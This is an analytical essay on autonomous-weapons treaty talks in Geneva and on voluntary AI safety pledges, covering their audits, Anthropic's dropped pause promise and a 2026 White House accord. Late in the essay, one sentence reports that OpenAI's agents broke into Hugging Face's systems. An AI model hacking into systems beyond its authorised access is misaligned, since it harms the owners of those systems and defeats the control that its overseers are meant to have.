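The conference that had to decide what came next met from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty and wanted to finish within a year. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for the same timetable, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

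The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and proposed to spend five years on them, as IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports. American delegates also pointed to that week's talks between Trump and Xi on human control. The preference for guidelines was consistent with the American position in 2021, when the delegation said a non-binding text would help clarify what existing law requires.

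Russia fought mostly over procedure. On the opening day it refused to adopt the agenda unless observers, who include the European Union and campaign groups, spoke only at the end. No other state supported this, but adopting the agenda requires consensus, so delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. This was foreseeable, because Russia had forced the annual meeting into the same informal mode in November 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, and again a year later, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

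Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays The Guardian's account that China was willing to consider a new protocol, but this may commit China to less than it seems. In 2018 China described the weapons it would ban as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could ban it and keep nearly everything it is likely to build.

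Reports differ on the positions of France and Germany. The broadcaster NPR, cited by IBTimes UK, counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, but The Guardian listed them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Perhaps France and Germany supported the timetable while hoping for a weaker final text.

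HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that late on the last day, a draft still proposed to "launch negotiations" on a protocol that would largely restate existing law and perhaps add to it. A diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. By then the delegates had moved to a smaller room, where they crowded around the Russian representative.

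The talks ended just before five on Saturday morning. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The agreed mandate does not include the word. The parties have also not committed to adopting a binding text, or any text, when the experts' two years end.

The missing word matters more for what its removal shows about the governments that insisted on removing it than for its legal meaning. In 2019 the UN General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry statement that treats the new mandate as permission to begin drafting. But Russia or the United States can still refuse to recommend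 a binding protocol in 2028, and neither has shown any sign of changing its position.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year (both quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The Red Cross still wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews reports that it also urged states to follow through on the October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

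That figure probably overstates the support for a treaty, because a government can vote for negotiations in New York and still hope that they produce only guidelines. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Still, states are clearly moving towards negotiations. The resolution that 156 states voted for in 2025 was milder, and asked the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

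### Who has cited the landmine ban

Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) blamed a weak result on a decision process that lets one or a few states block what most want. After the Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations in December 2021, a campaign statement published by UNA-UK compared the situation to the conditions that had produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. More than 100 states had agreed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, in 2008 after talks in the CCW stalled. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* also described how willing states might first agree among themselves and then put pressure on the others, as they had with mines.

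Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said it was time for determined states to lead an outside process (quoted in Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*). A spokeswoman for the campaign expected New Zealand or Austria to begin one, according to a Reuters report carried by Newstes.

Neither did. Five years later Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, complained that some states were "weaponizing" consensus, but her organisation was again asking the CCW for a mandate. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross did the same. In August 2026 they said that the November conference offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The idea of leaving returned only after the conference failed to produce a mandate to negotiate. The title of Future of Life Institute's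 *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) continues "We must take the issue elsewhere". InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials also think states should be ready to consider another forum.

### Why governments have stayed

Many of the governments that could leave the talks still want the main producers to take part. The 1997 landmine treaty had the support of important producers, including Britain, France, South Africa and Italy, which had been one of the largest exporters of mines. If The Guardian's list is right, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey would all hesitate to join a strict treaty on autonomous weapons. Its founding members would then mostly be countries that make few such weapons.

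The CCW has also made just enough progress that leaving seems premature. After each disappointing conference, the experts received a slightly better mandate and a new deadline. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted on the last night in November that delegates could not leave with nothing. A complete collapse might have led them to negotiate in another capital, but two more years of work gives them a reason to wait.

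Autonomous weapons are harder to campaign against than landmines. By the 1990s doctors could show what mines did to farmers and children, and anybody could recognise a mine. A drone that chooses its own target may look the same as one steered by a soldier, and armies seldom explain how much a person decided. Campaigners say that autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, while experts cited by IBTimes UK say that nobody has shown that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. A treaty would need a definition that remains workable despite this disagreement.

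The five governments that have just left the mine ban did so because Russia had never joined it. They are unlikely to sign another treaty that binds them but not Russia, especially when Ukraine depends so heavily on drones in its war with Russia.

### Whether a treaty without the main producers is worth having

Supporters say a treaty can change how countries outside it behave, because banks stop lending to manufacturers, exporters lose customers, and armies avoid a weapon that their allies have outlawed. The United States has never joined the mine ban, but for decades it neither used nor exported anti-personnel mines on any large scale. The ban can't be the whole reason, since Congress stopped American exports in 1992, five years before any country signed, but it probably made the policy harder to reverse.

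Critics reply that such a treaty binds only countries that would not have used the weapon anyway. Many members of the mine ban had no plans to use mines, while Russia, which did, stayed out and used them. The withdrawals strengthen this objection because they suggest that even governments that made a real sacrifice by joining will leave once they think they need the weapon.

A hypothetical calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a weak consensus text would cut the use of autonomous weapons by 10% everywhere, and a strict treaty would cut it by 90% among its members. If the members account for 30% of all use, the strict treaty cuts the total by 27% even if no one else changes. If they account for only 5%, it cuts the total by 4.5%, and outsiders would have to cut their use by about 6% for the treaty to match the weak text. If those members would have given up the weapons anyway,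 outsiders would have to cut their use by about 10.5%. An autonomous weapons treaty joined only by willing states is probably closer to the 5% case than the 30% one, so its value would depend almost entirely on its influence over armies that refused to join.

A third possibility, based on the ban on blinding lasers, is to prohibit only the weapons that their producers would also give up. Russia, China and the United States have all joined the laser ban, and no army is known to have deployed the weapon it forbids. Delegates could try for a similar ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off, or on any that target people but not vehicles or buildings. The first ban would be easy to agree on but might achieve very little, while armies would be more likely to resist the second because it would matter more. Lasers designed to blind were also a minor weapon in 1995, whereas the leading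 military powers are spending heavily on autonomy.

### Known, and only partly blocked

Governments knew the lesson about consensus. Five of the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026 (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had helped lead the landmine or cluster munition talks. Some of their diplomats may be too young to remember those talks, but their ministries have the files and campaigners keep reminding them.

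The objectors blocked any use of that knowledge within the CCW. The parties can replace the consensus rule only by consensus, and Russia would not agree to lose its veto. Meyer warned against blaming Russia alone, saying "nobody's innocent". A government that dislikes a treaty can let Russia object all week and then accept the compromise with apparent regret. Thöni's remark that several delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" gives some support to the suspicion that this happens.

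No rule stopped Austria or New Zealand from inviting governments to negotiate in another city, outside the forum. They knew the lesson of the landmine ban but have so far chosen not to follow it. The ban's troubles give them better reasons for this choice than they had in 2021. There is too little public evidence to say how carefully they weighed it, or whether they simply preferred to accept the forum's next mandate.

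Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons also have an option between requiring unanimity and negotiating in a small group. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained and were not bound, though China joined in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have the votes to try this, but they don't yet have a finished text. They could use the next two years in the CCW to write one. They could also announce now that they will take it to the General Assembly if the experts cannot agree by 2028, just as Axworthy set a date for the landmine treaty before it was written.

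## AI summits and company commitments

Since 2023 governments have collected several sets of voluntary commitments from the companies that build frontier AI, some at the White House and others at international summits. No parliament has to ratify these commitments, and no state can veto them, whereas Russia could hold up the weapons talks in Geneva because every decision needed its consent. But a company can sign a commitment and then carry on as before. American chemical companies made a similar promise in 1989, and two management scholars later measured the results.

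### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, whatever each company's record. The main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce, so a firm could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

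King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using a federal register of toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a factory of its size and type that year.

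Members started out dirtier than other firms in their sectors, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, largely because that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They are fairly confident that the programme did not speed up improvement, but cautious about claiming that it slowed it. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The two economists also found that members had far fewer accidents, so the programme may have improved safety even though it failed to reduce pollution.

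*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains the risk with two terms from the economics of insurance. Under adverse selection, firms with poor records join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Under moral hazard, firms make less effort after joining. The emissions data only partly fit this account. Dirtier firms joined more often at the start, but King and Lenox found no sign of dirty firms rushing in later or clean ones leaving. Large, well-known companies also joined more often, presumably because they had more reputation to lose, and they may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

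Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. The association could therefore have pointed to a real fall in pollution that its pledge did little to cause. Only the comparison with non-members revealed how little the pledge had contributed.

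By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify. It later required outside certification of the management system too. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the study with directly helping to improve the programme. If so, this is a rare case of a retrospective review changing a pledge. But industry leaders had already admitted by 1998 that gentle pressure might not be enough, and the security programme came within a year of the September 2001 attacks. We also can't tell from the new rules whether emissions then fell faster than they would have anyway.

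King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with American nuclear operators, who set up their own inspection body after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. That body twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", but they warn that they studied only one programme. Hoffman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about enforcement in treaties.

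### What AI companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

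Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, made a stronger promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor that other regulation would have to accompany it.

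### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point only when documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

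Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 earned no points, and the group earned 8 of a possible 48, or 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't match the scores they report.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information about risks with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got those points automatically because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did averaged 84%.

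A zero in this audit means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke a promise. The companies had never agreed to publish most of this information, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against thieves in detail. But five companies published something useful about how they protect their weights, so the others could probably do more.

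The audit also cannot show whether signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, with no comparison from before the pledge. All 16 reported what their models could do, for example, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

### How vague wording affects the score

Under one White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is hard to judge when a team has been empowered. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection met that standard. A more generous scorer might have accepted any company with a trust and safety team. On protecting children, Meta earned a point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

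The two people who scored each company disagreed at first on 117 of the 480 judgements. A judge who settled all of these in the companies' favour would have produced an industry average 24 percentage points higher than one who settled them all against the companies. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, though some of it arose because companies publish unequal amounts of detail.

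Imprecision about which models a pledge covers can matter even more. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have signed without taking on any obligations. The September version fixed this by using each company's own most advanced model as the baseline for its new ones.

### Assessing the Seoul pledge

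Part of the Seoul pledge was to publish a framework, which is easy to check. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve published frameworks by the spring of 2025, so about 60% of the 20 signatories had kept that part within a year.

In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit group, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best parts of every framework would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company had said what level of capability would make it pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. But the missing pause thresholds concern the companies' central promise, which was to stop if they could not reduce the risks.

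Even when a company appears to have broken a commitment, it can be hard to prove. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The company had called the first version experimental, and the Seoul text had no rule on whether that counted as a release and no deadline for the report that had to follow. No government or summit was responsible for settling the dispute.

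### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | What governments agreed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and states should study the risks together | Nobody prominent: 28 countries signed, including the United States and China, and the European Union |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work on shared thresholds for severe risks | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
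| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven broad aims, such as wider access to AI and its use in science | None of the leading AI powers |

Britain said the Paris text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. In his speech at the summit, Vice-President Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later, Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, along with China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed and that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 signatories.

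The New Delhi text probably attracted so many signatures partly because it required so little. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) also describes a change of subject, from the dangers of AI to spreading its benefits. Companies made two new promises at the summit, to share combined data on how people use AI and to improve their testing in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes both as voluntary. Neither promise followed up on the thresholds or the commitment to stop made in Seoul.

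No summit seems to have formally reviewed the promises made at the one before. The Paris summit was the natural time to do so because the companies' frameworks were due by then, and ministers in Seoul had also hoped to discuss risk thresholds before the Paris meeting. The Paris statement did not mention thresholds. Three days before the summit opened, the British government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but the update note records only that more companies had joined. The series has no permanent staff and each host chooses its own theme, so a new host gains little by checking whether promises made at the previous summit were kept. The parties to the Paris climate agreement, by contrast, have to report on their progress.

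The UN now has a forum that could take on this job. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The dialogue produces a chairs' summary but has no mandate to judge whether anyone kept a promise. American officials have rejected central control of AI by international bodies, so they would be unlikely to welcome such a mandate.

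Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run it with nearly 6 million francs from the government (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups want the summit to focus on extreme risks and aim for results that others can verify. The government has so far emphasised innovation and light regulation. An easy way to start would be a table showing which of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework and what each has changed since.

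### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In it, the company promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, Anthropic instead commits to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

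Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a reasonable concern, and the company changed its policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and it was easy to predict in 2023 that competitors would keep going. A government that had put off legislation because it trusted the promise would have had no say when Anthropic removed it.

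The change is hard to call a breach of the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and can revise them. A pledge to pause if the other leading developers also pause might be easier to keep, since no company would fall behind by honouring it. But each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped, which is the same verification problem that AI treaties face.

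### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

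The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

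The accord had no deadlines at first. Administration officials and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date too.

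| Weakness of earlier pledges | What the accord and the December dates add | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear who inside the company is responsible | An internal team and a board committee | Largely |
| Few deadlines | Dates for the team, the auditor and the controls | Largely |
| No outside check | An external auditor for each company | Partly |
| Vague wording | "Robust" controls, with the companies to agree on standards later | Not yet |
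| Little public evidence | Reports to the board, with no duty to publish them | No |
| No penalty | Nothing | No |

The external auditor is the accord's most important addition, since neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge required one. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client.

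A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The AI companies could adopt random assignment and central payment without waiting for a law, for example by paying into a shared fund that assigned the auditors.

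The accord's four layers are much like the checks on a company's accounts: internal controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee. In finance, however, American law requires the audit, standard rules define what the auditor looks for, and a public board has inspected auditors since the Enron scandal. The accord has no equivalent to any of these. It also covers fewer companies than the 2023 commitments, with Microsoft and Amazon among those missing.

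The drafters could have learned about outside checks from the earlier pledges, but there is no public sign that they did. The clause about hacking suggests that they were responding to a more recent event, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only two months earlier. The accord includes one of the changes that a review of the earlier pledges would have recommended, but on current evidence it does not count as a case of applying their lessons.

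### Whether pledges lead to law

Defenders of voluntary pledges see them as a first step. Companies can try different methods of managing a new risk before anyone knows which rules would work, and legislators can later require the best methods. Governments can also get a pledge within weeks, while a law may take years.

The California law that makes large developers report serious incidents gives this argument some support. It also requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The duty to publish closely resembles the one companies accepted voluntarily in Seoul, but the law leaves out their promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. A company may even weaken its framework, for example by dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

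The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks from their most powerful models. Its code of practice, which explains how to do this, draws on the companies' frameworks. However, negotiators had settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. The pledges may have shaped the details, but they could not have caused Europe's decision to regulate.

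South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, now also has an AI law. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the law took effect on 22 January 2026 and includes duties on safety and transparency. Korean legislators were already working on AI bills before the summit. Fines under the law are capped at about $20,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

Laws now require much of the disclosure that companies promised, but they prohibit very little of what companies promised not to do. This is perhaps because a company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires it to, whereas a legal duty to stop could cost it billions.

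Pledges can also give a government a reason not to legislate. The companies said in 2023 that their commitments would last until regulation replaced them, and Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI when Trump signed the accord three years later. In December 2025, he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which could include laws that have made pledges legally binding. But government rules don't always outlast pledges. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order requiring developers to report their safety tests, while the White House commitments formally remained in place.

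The signatories of the 2026 accord accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The deadline, counted from the announcement on 4 October, is 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' minimum controls are due. Officials who report on time will probably have to judge the accord by whether the companies have hired an auditor. If they wait for the auditors' first findings before recommending for or against a law, they will have better evidence than anyone had about the 2023 commitments.
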